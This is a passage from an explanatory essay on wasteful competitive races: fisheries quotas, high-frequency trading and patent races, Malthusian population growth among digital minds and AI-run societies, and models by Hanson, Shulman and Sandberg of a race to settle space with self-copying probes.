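The fish lost to abandoned gear came to about 3% of what the fleet landed in the early 1990s. Low prices probably cost more. The whole catch came ashore within days, so processors froze most of it, and frozen halibut sells for less than fresh. British Columbia introduced quotas a few years before Alaska, and Knapp and Murphy report that the price its fishermen received rose by more than 50% in the first few years. If the quotas caused the whole increase, the race had been wasting at least a third of what the fish could have sold for. That estimate is too high for the market as a whole, because Canadian boats could sell fresh fish while Alaska's season was closed, and when Alaska adopted quotas, prices rose there and fell in Canada. These figures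 also leave out the cost of the unnecessary boats and crews, which a full dissipation rate would include.

The prospect of secure claims set off a second race before the first one ended. Fishermen expected the government to give away quotas based on past catches, so newcomers joined and older fishermen put off retiring. Some fished at a loss for years to build a catch record. Rivals in space might do the same if they expected a future treaty to recognize whatever each already occupied.

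The quotas also hurt people who did not receive them. Newcomers had to buy quota that the first owners had received for free. Boats no longer needed to unload at the nearest harbour, so some small, remote ports lost business to larger ones. The quotas ended the race but did not guarantee plenty of fish, and by 2017 the halibut stock was near its historic low, possibly for reasons other than fishing.

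### Speed races in financial markets

When the price of a share changes in one market, offers at the old price stay open elsewhere for an instant. The first trader to accept one makes a small profit at the expense of whoever made the offer. Trading firms have paid for microwave links, undersea cables and specialized computers to reach these offers first.

Researchers had trouble measuring these races because ordinary market data leave out the losers' failed attempts to trade. In *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) used every message between traders and the London Stock Exchange over 43 days in 2015, including those attempts. Shares in each of the 100 largest companies had an average of 537 races a day. The winner most often beat the next trader by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. An average race was worth about £2, but races made up about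 a fifth of all trading in these shares.

Aquilina and colleagues estimate that such races in the world's stock markets are worth about $5 billion a year, with a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion. This is the size of the prize, most of which moves from one trader to another. The waste is what firms spend on speed, which the study did not measure. Six firms won 82% of the races, so the spending can be roughly estimated by assuming six equal rivals. In Tullock's contest with r = 1, they would spend five sixths of the prize, or about $4.2 billion. An all-pay auction may be a better match because the slower message won only about 4% of the time. In such an auction, the firms would spend the whole $5 billion on average.

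Some of this spending produces useful things. An undersea cable can carry telephone calls and scientific data as well as share orders. But cutting the last few millionths of a second from transmission time has no value to anyone outside the race.

A rule change could remove the prize for arriving first. In a *frequent batch auction*, an exchange collects orders for a brief interval and then processes them all together, so arriving slightly earlier within the interval brings no advantage. Aquilina and colleagues calculate that ending the races would cut investors' trading costs by 17%. When they wrote, regulators had not agreed on any reform, and the firms that profit from the races had good reason to oppose one. An outside enforcer is therefore not enough to end a wasteful race if it cannot see the loss clearly or if the winners can influence it.

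### Patent races

Companies working on the same invention may race because only one of them can get the patent. Thompson and Kuhn (2017), in *Does Winning a Patent Race lead to more follow-on Innovation?*, found that such races are common, especially in information technology. They also found that winners do more follow-on research than losers, so winning affects which inventions come next. They did not estimate how much money the losers waste, which would be hard because a losing company still learns things it can use elsewhere.

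Better information seems to reduce duplication. The United States began publishing most patent applications 18 months after filing, and *Early Disclosure of Invention and Reduced Duplication* found less duplicated research afterwards. A company that learns it has already lost a race can move its researchers to another problem. Rivals in space would get this information late. If two holders sent ships to the same distant galaxy, the slower one might not learn it had lost until its ship arrived.

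### How a race for space would differ

Governments backed most of the reforms described here, but holders of advanced AI would have no higher authority over them. The closest precedent is the California gold rush, which began before there was a civilian government to assign claims. Miners wrote their own rules, usually once 20 or 30 of them had gathered in a district. The first miner to reach a spot could claim it, up to a fixed size, and keep it only while working it. Juries of a dozen or more miners settled disputes. More than 600 mining camps eventually formed across the West, and farmers elsewhere set up similar claim clubs. Liberty Fund (2021) quotes Anderson and Hill's explanation that the members wanted an orderly process because they would have borne the losses from a wasteful one themselves.

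These groups succeeded partly because their members were few, had similar backgrounds and could watch one another. Libecap notes that miners did not cooperate in a camp where Americans and Mexicans had very different ideas about law. Holders of advanced AI could differ more than those miners did. Except for any with locust-like values, they would have the same incentive to avoid waste. But they could not gather within a few days to stop a holder in another galaxy from cheating.

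Travel times would make mistakes hard to correct. Alaska's fishermen saw prices rise in Canada and had quotas of their own within a few years. Journeys between stars would take years to many thousands of years, and the longest journeys between galaxies would take billions. If a ship left at 99% of the speed of light and its owners agreed 1,000 years later to call it back, their message would take another 99,000 years to reach it, even at the speed of light. Holders would therefore have to agree on most of the rules before the ships left, or build the ships to obey rules written later.

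The prize would also be far larger than anything the rivals owned at the start, so their budgets would limit the waste in the first stage of the race, as in the larger versions of Dai's two-galaxy model. Fishermen can borrow from the rest of the economy and spend as much as their catch is worth, but they can't use the halibut they have just caught to build a faster boat for the same day's fishing. A holder could turn the first star systems it reached into fuel and ships for reaching the next ones, and keep doing so throughout the *frontier phase*, when unclaimed resources in space still go to whoever arrives first.

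## Models of population growth and selection among AI-run societies

Holders can still outgrow one another after every resource has an owner. The economist Thomas Malthus argued around 1800 that higher incomes let workers raise more children, whose labour then pushes incomes back down to *subsistence*, the least that workers can live on. Since then, economies have mostly grown faster than populations. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) attributes this to most people wanting fewer children than they could support and to children taking about 15 years to mature. Neither constraint need apply to digital minds. A copy of a trained mind can start work at once, and Bostrom thinks a population of such minds could double within days.

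Even a much slower rate is enough for Malthus's result. Suppose that 1 million digital minds share enough resources to run 1 billion. The number of minds doubles every year, while resources double every ten years:

| Year | Minds | Minds the resources could run | Income per mind, as a multiple of its running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 million | 1 billion | 1,000 |
| 5 | 32 million | 1.4 billion | 44 |
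| 10 | 1 billion | 2 billion | 2 |
| 11 | 2 billion | 2.1 billion | 1.05 |
| 20 | 4 billion | 4 billion | 1 |

Without growth in resources, income would have fallen to the running cost after ten years, so the growth delayed this by about a year. Settling space would not delay it much longer. Bostrom points out that even a civilization spreading in all directions at the speed of light would gain resources too slowly to match exponential population growth. If resources are evenly spread, a civilization that had expanded for 1,000 years would need another 260 years to double its resources.

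Even if few minds want to be copied, their copies can drive wages down. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) imagines a contract lawyer who is an *upload*, a working software model of a particular person's brain. She agrees to a copy whenever it could earn enough to find life worth living, even after repaying a loan for its hardware. Unless somebody stops her, she keeps copying herself until lawyers' wages fall to the lowest wage she would accept. Many other lawyers lose their jobs, and copies of her make up a large share of those still working. Hanson told Gizmodo that the wage for a job would fall to the cost of the hardware, plus a share of the cost of training, plus whatever it takes to get two productive uploads to compete for that job. If a million copies share a training cost of $1 million, each has to earn back only $1.

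Hanson, quoted in Econlib (2009), also applies the argument to ordinary people, whose numbers grow more slowly. He argues that if people are free to choose how many children to have, some will eventually inherit an inclination to double their numbers at least once a century, and the economy cannot keep doubling that fast forever.

### Wages and the owners' surplus

Copying lowers what each worker earns, but it can raise total income at the same time. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, shows this with a standard formula for an economy's output:

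Y = A × L^a × K^b × W^c

Here A is the level of technology, L is labour, K is machines and other capital, and W is land, which stands for any essential resource that nobody can make more of. The exponents add up to 1. In a competitive market, a worker's wage equals the output that one more worker would add, which is aY/L. If labour and capital both double while land stays fixed, output less than doubles, so the wage falls.

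Better technology can outweigh this, and Barnett thinks wages may well rise for many years after AI can do every job. But productivity cannot keep growing indefinitely. Even at 1% a year, it would multiply by about 10^129 over 30,000 years, a factor far larger than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slows, wages fall towards the cost of running an AI worker, which could be less than a person needs for food. Barnett guesses a one in three chance that human wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100.

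Suppose that labour's exponent is 0.6 and the number of minds rises 1,000-fold while everything else stays the same. Output rises 63-fold and the wage falls by 94%. The owners of land and machines still receive 40% of output, so their income also rises 63-fold. When the wage reaches the cost of running a mind, the workers have nothing to spare, but 40% of output is still available for whatever the owners value. The table above shows no surplus because it assumes that the owners spend their share on copies too.

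People who own enough land or shares could therefore live well without a useful wage. People without such assets would depend on those who have them. Barnett adds welfare payments and charity as other possible sources of income. In *What the Future Holds*, the economist Bryan Caplan says he agrees with Hanson that humans may stay well above subsistence while a far larger number of machines earn only enough to keep running.

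### Whether owners can keep the surplus

Secure ownership protects an owner's wealth, but not its share of total wealth. Suppose two holders start with equal wealth that earns 10% a year. One reinvests everything, while the other spends half its earnings on things it enjoys. After 30 years, the second holder is four times as rich as at the start but has only 20% of their combined wealth. After 100 years, it is 130 times as rich as at the start but has less than 1%.

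A holder's share stops shrinking when growth stops. Owning land also protects that share better than owning machines, because a holder that never sells its half of the land keeps collecting half the income from land, however many factories its rival builds. So in a settled world with secure borders, a holder could enjoy its surplus indefinitely. Bostrom still considers a shrinking share a disaster, because rivals that only want to grow would take resources that others could have put to better use. That loss comes mainly from resources that nobody owned to begin with.

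No court protects one holder's property from another. Bostrom expects the more productive side to gain more from theft, whether by attack or by slow political influence. A rival that reinvests everything can also switch its whole surplus to weapons. The harder it is to seize territory than to hold it, the less of its own surplus the other holder must then spend on defence.

### Whether a crowded future is a loss

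Hanson sees advantages in a crowded future. He expects total wealth to rise, and expects selection to favour minds that value life even when it is hard or short. He also argues that poor uploads need not live in cramped conditions. He calculates that an upload could run a body 7 millimetres tall at about 260 times human speed, and that billions could live in roomy quarters in one high-rise building, given enough power and cooling. He concludes that everyone could do better by accepting uploads, or at worst taxing them, than by trying to delay them.

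The lawyer in Hanson's example copies herself only if she expects the copy to be glad to exist. This safeguard fails if somebody steals a copy, and he warns that one theft could lead to millions of copies tortured into working as slaves. It also weakens over time if the minds most willing to make copies become the majority, because their willingness is then poor evidence that the copies have good lives. Assadi notes that competition could give digital workers more joy in their work or more fear of doing it badly.

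Suppose, though, that the lives are only just worth living. One world might have 1 billion minds with a wellbeing of 100 each, and another 1 trillion minds with a wellbeing of 1 each, where 0 is a life that is neither good nor bad for the one who lives it. The second world is ten times better on the *total view*, which adds up everyone's wellbeing, but 100 times worse on the *average view*, which divides that total by the number of minds.

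Both views have implications that many people reject. The total view implies that a large enough population with lives barely worth living is better than any smaller population with excellent lives, which the philosopher Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. The average view implies that adding happy people makes the world worse if everyone else is happier, and that adding people in torment improves a world where everyone else suffers even more. The two views agree if life at subsistence is bad enough. In this example, the crowded world is a loss on both views if wellbeing there is below 0.1.

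### Selection against costly values

Bostrom is more concerned that competition could remove what makes lives valuable. In one of his scenarios, digital minds hire specialized modules to do their arithmetic, then their writing, and eventually their personal decisions. More efficient competitors gradually replace the minds that insist on doing these things themselves. The result could be a rich and technologically advanced society in which nobody is conscious. In another scenario, the workers remain conscious but have no time for friendship, music or play, because the economy rewards endless dull work.

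Evolution produced animals that sing and people who dance, often because a display that takes a lot of effort or wealth is hard to fake and so shows that the performer is fit or rich. Bostrom doubts that this would protect such activities among digital minds. Many displays exist to attract mates, and minds that copy themselves don't need mates. An auditor could check a mind's abilities directly, much as a bank checks a customer's statements instead of their watch. Some displays also have little value in themselves, such as the ceremonies in which Kwakiutl chiefs competed by destroying their own wealth.

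The writer Scott Alexander made a more general version of the argument in his 2014 essay *Meditations on Moloch*. He argued that whenever competitors can gain an advantage by giving up something they value, those that give it up replace those that don't. Once everyone has given it up, nobody has an advantage and the thing they valued is gone. Alexander imagines rats that make art on an island with plenty of food. When the island fills up, rats that give up art to look for food survive slightly more often, and after some generations none of the rats make art.

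Alexander thinks four things have kept this process in check: spare resources, physical limits on how hard anyone can work, the need to please customers and voters, and coordination. Cheap copying would use up the spare resources. Digital workers might not need rest, and companies that no longer needed human workers or customers would have less reason to please them. That would leave coordination as the main check.

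*Slaying Alexander's Moloch* replies that Alexander seems to assume people are completely selfish, and that niceness can win if they are only 95% selfish. This is a good reply when people are choosing whether to cheat one another. It is weaker against selection, which removes traits that lead to fewer copies, whatever the motives of those who have them. But kindness may not reduce the number of copies overall, since others may prefer to deal with someone they can trust.

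How long a trait lasts depends on how much it reduces copying and how quickly minds copy themselves. Suppose that 99% of minds have a valued trait and that it reduces the number of copies they leave by 1% in each generation. After about 900 generations, only 1% of minds have it. That would take people about 23,000 years, but minds that replaced themselves every week would get there in under 18 years. A trait that did not reduce copying would not decline. Bostrom says there is no strong reason to assume either that valued traits will be a disadvantage or that they won't.

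### When selection decides the outcome

Assadi uses the term *evolutionary future* for one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. A world government, strong coordination or a strong advantage for defenders could each prevent it. If nothing else could, the probability of an evolutionary future is at least the probability that all three are absent. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 70% chance of no world government, a 60% chance of no strong coordination given that, and a 50% chance of no strong defensive advantage given both. Multiplying these gives 21%. The true probability could be higher, because a world government might have the power to stop the competition but not use it.

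Many countries keep practices that seem to put them at a disadvantage. For example, Assadi notes that they often restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer. He suggests that technology now changes too fast for selection to eliminate such practices, because a practice that gives an advantage today may not do so for long. If progress eventually slows, selection will have time to take effect. By then competition may also have changed what the leading powers want, so an agreement to stop competing would preserve the winners' values instead of today's.

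In a related argument from 2025, Kulveit and colleagues described *gradual disempowerment*, in which people slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and government as AI systems replace them. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that they describe a process that only reinforces itself and leave out the resistance it would provoke. People might organize against AI, and countries might adopt it at very different speeds.

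That objection is stronger for a single society than for several rivals. If voters in one country insist on keeping people in charge and this makes the country less productive, it may fall behind countries without such resistance. Resistance would have to succeed in all the leading countries, or the slower ones would have to be secure enough to tolerate falling behind.

### Ways to stop or survive the pressure

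Bostrom concludes that only a singleton could control evolution over the long run. Without one, a power that supported valued but unproductive activities would lose ground to rivals that did not, and might abandon those activities early if it foresaw this. *Non-Malthusian Scenarios* lists ways to avoid life near subsistence, several of which do not require a singleton. It warns against calling any outcome inevitable before asking whether one has thought of every way it might not happen.

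A holder could stop its own values from drifting without anyone else's agreement. Bostrom expects error-correcting codes to make copying errors negligible, and a mind that wanted to improve itself could first give a trusted copy the authority to undo any change it would not have approved of. Assadi adds that people could reset an AI system whose goals had shifted. But minds also change through learning and through combining parts in new ways, which error-correcting codes do not prevent. Stable values also would not stop rivals that already cared only about growth, and such rivals could save time by not checking what their successors wanted.

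A holder could also use workers that don't share its values. It can love music while its workers care only about engineering, just as the bricklayers who build a concert hall need not be musical. Bostrom accepts that workers without valuable lives of their own could be useful if they increased the resources available to others. This approach also requires no agreement, but the workers must remain loyal, and if they are conscious, their own lives matter too. The holder still falls behind if it spends its surplus while rivals reinvest theirs. Assadi notes that Carl Shulman and Paul Christiano have suggested that a holder could postpone its enjoyment and compete as hard as its rivals. This works only if spending eventually becomes safe.

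Limits on reproduction would deal with poverty directly. Suppose that one holder allows only a hundredth as many minds as an equally large neighbour whose workers earn just their running cost. With labour's exponent at 0.6 as before, the first holder's workers earn 6.3 times their running cost, but the neighbour produces about sixteen times as much. Because the neighbour has to spend 60% of its output on keeping its workers running, it could spend only about seven times as much on weapons. If that would be enough to conquer the smaller population, limits are safe only when all the holders that could attack agree to them and have a way to detect hidden copies. An agreement strong enough to control every holder's population would come close to being a singleton.

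Good defences could make that agreement unnecessary. If attacking took more than seven times as many resources as defending, the holder with fewer minds could match its neighbour's entire military effort and keep its limits. Assadi's historical parallel is the hunter-gatherers of the Andaman Islands, who kept their way of life while farmers took over the mainland, because for a long time farmers had no ships that could reach them. Such defences would protect only what a holder already had, and faster-growing rivals could still be first to reach unowned resources.

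## Hanson's model of a race to settle space

Rapid growth is most useful where resources are still unowned. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) worked out how settlers would behave after many generations of racing one another outward from their home star. He wanted to explain why, in such an old and enormous universe, we see no sign of other civilizations and many resources that seem unused. He proposed that a wave of settlers could have passed through our region and moved on.

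Hanson's *Burning Cosmic Commons* (1999) does not estimate what fraction of resources the settlers would destroy. Hanson reported in the paper that the planetary science journal *Icarus* had asked him to revise and resubmit it, and he was still citing it as a working paper nine years later.

### Seeds and oases

In the model, space is nearly empty apart from scattered *oases*, such as stars, which hold most of the useful resources. A *seed* is a craft that lands at an oasis and builds a colony from what it finds there. The colony grows for a while and then spends its resources on launching new seeds toward oases farther out. Many of these seeds break down or hit dust on the way.

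Whoever lands first at an oasis keeps it, because nobody can enforce a claim to a place that nobody has reached. Hanson thinks such claims would be especially hard to enforce against seeds travelling at a large fraction of the speed of light. He also assumes that technology has stopped improving, that colonies make their own decisions, and that their values vary enough for selection to favour some over others.

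The average number of new seeds that each colony delivers safely to the next oases is:

G = R / (C × A)

R is the amount of resources the colony has left after growing for some time and building its launch equipment. C is the amount each seed requires, so R/C is the number of seeds the colony launches. A is the average number of seeds it must launch for one to survive the journey. A colony that launches 1,000 seeds on a journey that one in 100 survives has a G of 10.

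Waiting longer raises R, and flying farther raises A. If each seed flies a distance x, and T is the time from one landing to the next, including the colony's growth, the settlers advance at an average speed of x/T. At the *leading edge*, where the outermost settlers are, selection favours the plan with the highest x/T among those with G at least 1, because settlers with G below 1 would die out.

At the leading edge, G must be exactly 1, meaning that only one of the seeds from each oasis survives to start another colony. If G were 2, some settlers could launch a little sooner or fly a little farther and still have a G above 1. Their descendants would survive, pull ahead and become the new leading edge. This can continue until G falls to 1. Settlers who want more surviving descendants can have them only behind the front.

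In an example with invented numbers, seeds fly at half the speed of light, and half of those still working fail every 10 light-years they travel. The colony's growth slows after 30 years.

| Years of growth before launch | Seeds launched | Distance that one survives, on average | Years in flight | Average speed, as a share of light speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 | 40 light-years | 80 | 40% |
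| 30 | 256 | 80 light-years | 160 | 42% |
| 40 | 512 | 90 light-years | 180 | 41% |
| 60 | 1,024 | 100 light-years | 200 | 38% |

Launching after 30 years is fastest. A colony that sent its 256 seeds only 70 light-years would have two survivors instead of one, so its line would double every generation. But its average speed would be 41.2% of light speed instead of 42.1%, so after a million years it would be about 9,300 light-years behind.

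The leading settlers lose 255 of every 256 seeds, so they have a strong reason to make sturdier ones. If seeds were tough enough to halve the failure rate per light-year, one in 16 would survive the same journey, and they would be worth making even if each took 16 times the resources. The gain is larger on more dangerous journeys. Hanson calculates that a trillion ordinary seeds are worth the same as a million seeds that are twice as penetrating.

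### What the wave leaves behind

Some settlers fall behind the front through bad luck and find more of the oases there occupied. Hanson assumes that they keep their ancestors' values and still want descendants as close to the front as possible, so they hurry after it instead of building lasting civilizations. On average, each generation falls farther back and stays longer at an oasis before launching, but no settler will accept an oasis where growth is too slow. Collecting most of a star's light, for example, might take too long to be worth doing.

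The settlers therefore leave a lot unused, and some oases never receive a seed. Hanson compares the settlers to a wildfire that burns up the kindling but hardly touches the slow-burning trunks.

Hanson built the model to explain why so much of space looks unused, so it has to leave a great deal intact, even though the paper's title suggests that settlers burn nearly everything. One survey of 230 nearby stars like the Sun found that less than 1% of each star's light was being intercepted, and stars in general look as though nobody has mined them. If a wave of settlers did pass this way, it left almost all of the stars' mass where it was. That could still be a serious loss if the small part it took was the easiest to use. Without knowing what share of space's resources settlers would burn, we cannot calculate an overall loss from the model.

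Hanson notes that a slower wave of settlers with different values could follow the first and use the resources it left behind, in which case those resources would not be wasted. If both waves started from the same place and the second travelled at 79% of the first one's speed, it would reach about half the volume the first did, because volume grows with the cube of distance. He thought leaving out slower waves was perhaps the paper's most serious omission.

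Soon after the paper first appeared, Wei Dai suggested that if each region races only against its neighbours, it might concentrate its spending at its borders and leave its interior fairly untouched. Hanson (1998), in *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons*, doubted that an interior would stay untouched for long, but said someone would have to work out a model to be sure.

### Settlers who stop racing

In his 2008 book chapter *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson described the regions far behind the front differently. He assumed that no seed could reliably and quickly cross a million light-years in one voyage. Settlers would have to stop often, and at each stop selection could again favour the fastest. Those at the front would spend almost nothing on luxuries and would not care what state they left an oasis in.

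If every colony put everything into the race, the regions behind the frontier would contain little but wreckage and abandoned colonies. But selection works only weakly against leaving settlers behind. A line of settlers can remain competitive for a long time while diverting a tiny fraction of its resources, at colonies already far behind the frontier, to settlers who give up the race and stay. Even if they stay at only a few oases, their descendants can spread out and fill the area.

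In this model, the racers use up the best resources, and the people who stay behind use the rest. Hanson also assumes that conquering a developed oasis is not worthwhile, so the first settlers to stay can keep what they have. In the long run, most of space would then belong to the descendants of the racers who left settlers behind, particularly those who did so early. A holder that cared how those resources were used would have a good reason to leave settlers behind deliberately.

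Hanson estimated at least a 5% chance that the chapter's assumptions would apply well to at least 5% of our descendants in a million years.

He was more definite that holders could most easily prevent the race early, while the home system is growing and innovating quickly and can send later, better-equipped expeditions to overtake anyone who breaks the rules. This gets harder as growth slows, and eventually settlers at the front are too far away for threats or rewards to affect them. In a later post, *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*, Hanson argues that a world government that had restrained competition at home would want to ban independent colonies or control them tightly, because such colonies could bring the competition back.

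### Shulman's reply

Assadi concludes from the 1998 model that settlers who want to use resources for anything except copying themselves and claiming more space might gradually lose out, until the universe belongs mostly to those who want nothing else. Carl Shulman had argued in 2012 that this was unlikely in a universe like ours.

Shulman imagined two civilizations that begin to expand at about the same time from nearby stars. The Eudaimonians want to fill space with people living rich, happy lives. The Locusts only want to expand as fast as possible. If the Locusts were bound to win nearly everything, there would be little point in trying to prevent waste. But by the Eudaimonians' standards, an even split without waste could be half as good as having everything.

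Shulman expected the Eudaimonians to be almost exactly as competitive, because they can race just as hard and wait until they have reached the most distant galaxies before using the resources for happy lives. Their seeds would only need an extra instruction to do this. A seed already has to carry an AI system, maps of the sky and vast stores of technical knowledge, so the instruction might add one part in a billion to its data. Because most of the seed's mass would be machinery and shielding, he suggested that the extra data might slow it by only one part in a trillion. The seed could also carry a simple order to obey later messages, which would let people at home decide the details.

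Over a journey of 10 billion light-years, different speed penalties would have these effects:

| Speed penalty | Distance behind at the end |
|---|---|
| One part in a trillion | 0.01 light-years |
| One part in a billion | 10 light-years |
| One part in a million | 10,000 light-years |
| 1% | 100 million light-years |

At nearly the speed of light, a gap of 0.01 light-years is a delay of about four days. Random differences in route and damage would matter far more. A delay of 10,000 years would let a rival settle part of a large galaxy first, and one of 100 million years would let it settle the whole galaxy and many others nearby.

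Selection also operates over a limited distance. If the civilizations started 10 light-years apart and the slower one had a penalty of one part in a trillion, the faster one would have to travel 10 trillion light-years to overcome the slower one's head start in the direction away from its rival. But the expansion of space puts everything beyond some billions of light-years out of reach. Without that limit, even the smallest penalty would eventually let the faster civilization surround the slower one.

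The Eudaimonians would not necessarily turn into Locusts on the way either, since error correction could protect a seed's goals just as it could a digital mind's. Paul Christiano has made a related argument that evolution on Earth is a poor guide here, because animals rarely plan for the distant future and cannot make offspring that share their exact goals. He expects selection among agents that can do both to favour patience, whatever the patient agents ultimately want.

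Shulman thought the Eudaimonians would also burn resources early in the race, when a little extra speed could win many more galaxies. They would stop as unclaimed space ran out, because they would have no reason to burn the last oases they reached. This timing could limit the loss considerably. If galaxies are evenly spread and settlers burn every one they reach in the first half of the distance, but none after that, they destroy an eighth of the total. If they continue for 80% of the distance, they destroy about half.

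In a comment, Hanson largely accepted the argument. He wrote that a group that controlled much of the early frontier could end up with much of what was left unburned, if it competed as aggressively as everyone else and used an oasis only once the front had moved too far ahead for it to affect the race. He added that this would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman replied that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience.

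A holder has to establish the self-control before launch, and the planning may take time. If it spends 1,000 years deciding whether its colonies would create suffering, it arrives everywhere 1,000 years late. Over 10 billion light-years, that delay is equivalent to traveling slower by one part in 10 million. Patient holders could agree with each other to wait, but not with one that wanted to leave at once.

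### When locust-like settlers have an edge

The main challenge to Shulman's argument is Carlsmith's locust-like agent, which would burn a galaxy for a little extra speed. A patient settler would also burn a galaxy if the extra speed eventually won it more than one galaxy, which could easily happen early in the race. The locust-like settler therefore gains an advantage only when the extra speed from burning a galaxy wins less than one galaxy in return.

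Dai's two-galaxy model can show when that happens. Suppose again that each of two holders owns half a galaxy and that their shares of the unclaimed galaxies depend on how much each burns. This time one holder is locust-like and always burns everything it has, while the other burns only as much as pays off. (This variation is not Dai's.)

| Unclaimed galaxies | Patient holder burns | Patient holder's share of the unclaimed galaxies | Patient holder finishes with | With a treaty to burn nothing and split evenly |
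|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0% | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.21 | 29% | 0.59 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 50% | 1 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 50% | 5 | 5.5 |

If at least two galaxies are unclaimed, the patient holder burns everything too, and the locust-like holder gets no more than half. This supports Shulman's view for the early part of the race, when nearly everything is unclaimed. When little is left to claim, the patient holder stops competing and its rival takes the rest.

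A patient holder can keep pace and still waste its resources. With ten unclaimed galaxies, it gets its full half of them but burns everything it started with. Two patient holders could avoid this waste with a treaty if they could trust each other to keep it, but a locust-like rival would refuse to sign one. Carlsmith suggests that such a rival might also want to build weapons for their own sake, which would rule out an agreement to limit arms.

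The locust-like settlers' advantage matters only if somebody creates them, or selection produces them, early enough for them to get a place at the front. Shulman pointed out that launching the first seeds would take an enormous effort, and that few people would be excited about a project to spread Locusts. But a project that merely valued growth a little too much might attract plenty of support.

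For the race to waste most resources, burning more of them must also keep winning more territory, as Dai's formula assumes. If a small part of one galaxy could launch enough seeds at almost the highest possible speed, everyone could race at full speed and keep most of their resources.

The outcome also depends on whether locust-like settlers can take systems that others have already settled. One commenter on Carlsmith's talk thought defence had about an 80% chance of being easier than attack in most respects, and estimated that leaving locust-like settlers unrestrained would lose about 20% of the future's expected value. The two estimates are consistent if such settlers would take nearly everything when attack is easier and almost nothing when defence is easier.

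## Physical estimates of what a settlement race would use up

Physics partly determines how long rivals can keep winning territory by burning more resources. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, calculated how much a civilization would use up to travel fast if it had reached the limits of technology and could turn matter into energy without losses. He found that speeds close to that of light take only a tiny part of the resources within reach, and his report doesn't support the view that large-scale space settlement would waste a significant share of them. The report leaves open some ways rivals could still waste a lot.

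### What speed costs

Suppose that a holder has resources of mass R. It makes a fraction f of them into probes and turns the rest into energy to launch the probes. The energy this takes depends on the *Lorentz factor*, γ, which is 1 for an object at rest and grows without limit as its speed approaches the speed of light, c. A probe of mass m has a kinetic energy of (γ − 1)mc². Together the probes have a mass of fR, and the energy available to launch them is (1 − f)Rc², so:

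(γ − 1) × fRc² = (1 − f) × Rc²

R and c² cancel, which leaves γ = 1/f. An object's speed is c√(1 − 1/γ²), so the probes travel at:

v = c√(1 − f²)

A holder that makes half of its resources into probes can launch them at 86.6% of the speed of light. One that makes only a tenth into probes, and burns the other nine tenths, reaches 99.5%. The last column below ignores the expansion of the universe:

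| Share made into probes | Lorentz factor | Speed, as a share of light speed | Kinetic energy per kilogram, compared with the first row | Years behind a beam of light after 1 billion light-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 86.6% | 1 | 155 million |
| 10% | 10 | 99.5% | 9 | 5 million |
| 1% | 100 | 99.995% | 99 | 50,000 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 99.99995% | 999 | 500 |

Raising the Lorentz factor from 10 to 100 multiplies the kinetic energy by 11 and saves about 5 million years per billion light-years. Raising it from 100 to 1,000 multiplies the energy by about 10 and saves less than 50,000 years over the same distance.

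A holder without rivals would lose very little from a delay of 5 million years. At the rate Ord calculated for the expansion of space, it would make about 0.1% of the reachable volume unreachable. If the holder had a rival, the same delay could decide who gets a whole galaxy, so rivals would want to go much faster than any of them would need to alone. But by the last row of the table, only 500 years are left to save, and luck might matter more than speed.

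### Braking, dust and heat

A probe that has to stop at its destination may need to carry fuel for braking. With a perfect rocket, which turns all its fuel into light, each kilogram of payload requires a launch mass of 3.7 kilograms at a Lorentz factor of 2, and 19.9 kilograms at a factor of 10. For a fusion rocket, Sandberg's formula gives about 64,000 kilograms and 84 billion kilograms. Even with the perfect rocket, going from a factor of 10 to 100 raises the launch energy per kilogram of payload about a hundredfold, because the holder has to launch the extra fuel as well. Some probes could brake without fuel by using a magnetic sail against the thin gas in space. On very long journeys, the expansion of the universe would do much of the braking.

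Dust is a danger at these speeds. A grain weighing 2.5 millionths of a gram would hit a probe with a Lorentz factor of 2 with the energy of 54 kilograms of TNT. Sandberg assumes that a probe cannot survive an impact with more energy than the bonds between its atoms, which is about 66 million joules per kilogram for diamond. By that test, the grain would destroy a 1-kilogram probe travelling at more than 63% of the speed of light, while a 1-ton probe could survive it up to a Lorentz factor of about 290. The real limits may be lower, because an impact concentrates its damage in one part of the probe. Most interstellar dust is far lighter, but astronomers are unsure how many heavier grains there are.

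If some impacts are fatal whatever the design, a holder has to send spares, and the number of probes needed for one to arrive rises exponentially with distance. On a journey where a probe would meet one fatal grain on average, about three probes must leave for one to arrive. If the average is ten fatal grains, 22,000 must leave, and if it is 20, 485 million must. Splitting that last journey into two equal legs would cut the number to 22,000 for each leg, so the risk of fatal impacts favours more and shorter hops.

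The gas between the stars also strikes a fast probe like a beam of protons. At a Lorentz factor of 2, it delivers 46,000 watts per square metre, 34 times the strength of sunlight above Earth's atmosphere, and the heating grows roughly with the square of the Lorentz factor. A cube one metre across would reach the melting point of iron at a factor of about 12. A long, thin cylinder with a front of one square centimetre could go up to 96 before getting that hot. The practical speed limit may lie in that range unless holders find better shields or something tougher than ordinary matter.

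### How much a launch would take

Stuart Armstrong and Sandberg argued in an earlier paper, *Eternity in Six Hours* (2013), that a small fraction of one solar system would be enough to send a self-copying probe to every reachable galaxy. Each probe would then build others to settle the stars around it. The six hours in the title are a typical estimate of the time needed to launch all the probes, and the paper's most pessimistic estimate is 11,000 years, according to *[Crosspost] Relativistic Colonization*. Armstrong and Sandberg wanted to show that settlement on this scale was possible and did not try to find the fastest way to do it.

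Sandberg later considered aiming probes at individual stars. If a holder turned a whole solar system into probes and the energy to launch them at a Lorentz factor of 3.7, it could send more than 5 million kilograms towards each of the 10^22 stars he counts in the reachable universe. By his formula for a perfect braking rocket, that would be enough to deliver a 500-ton payload to each star.

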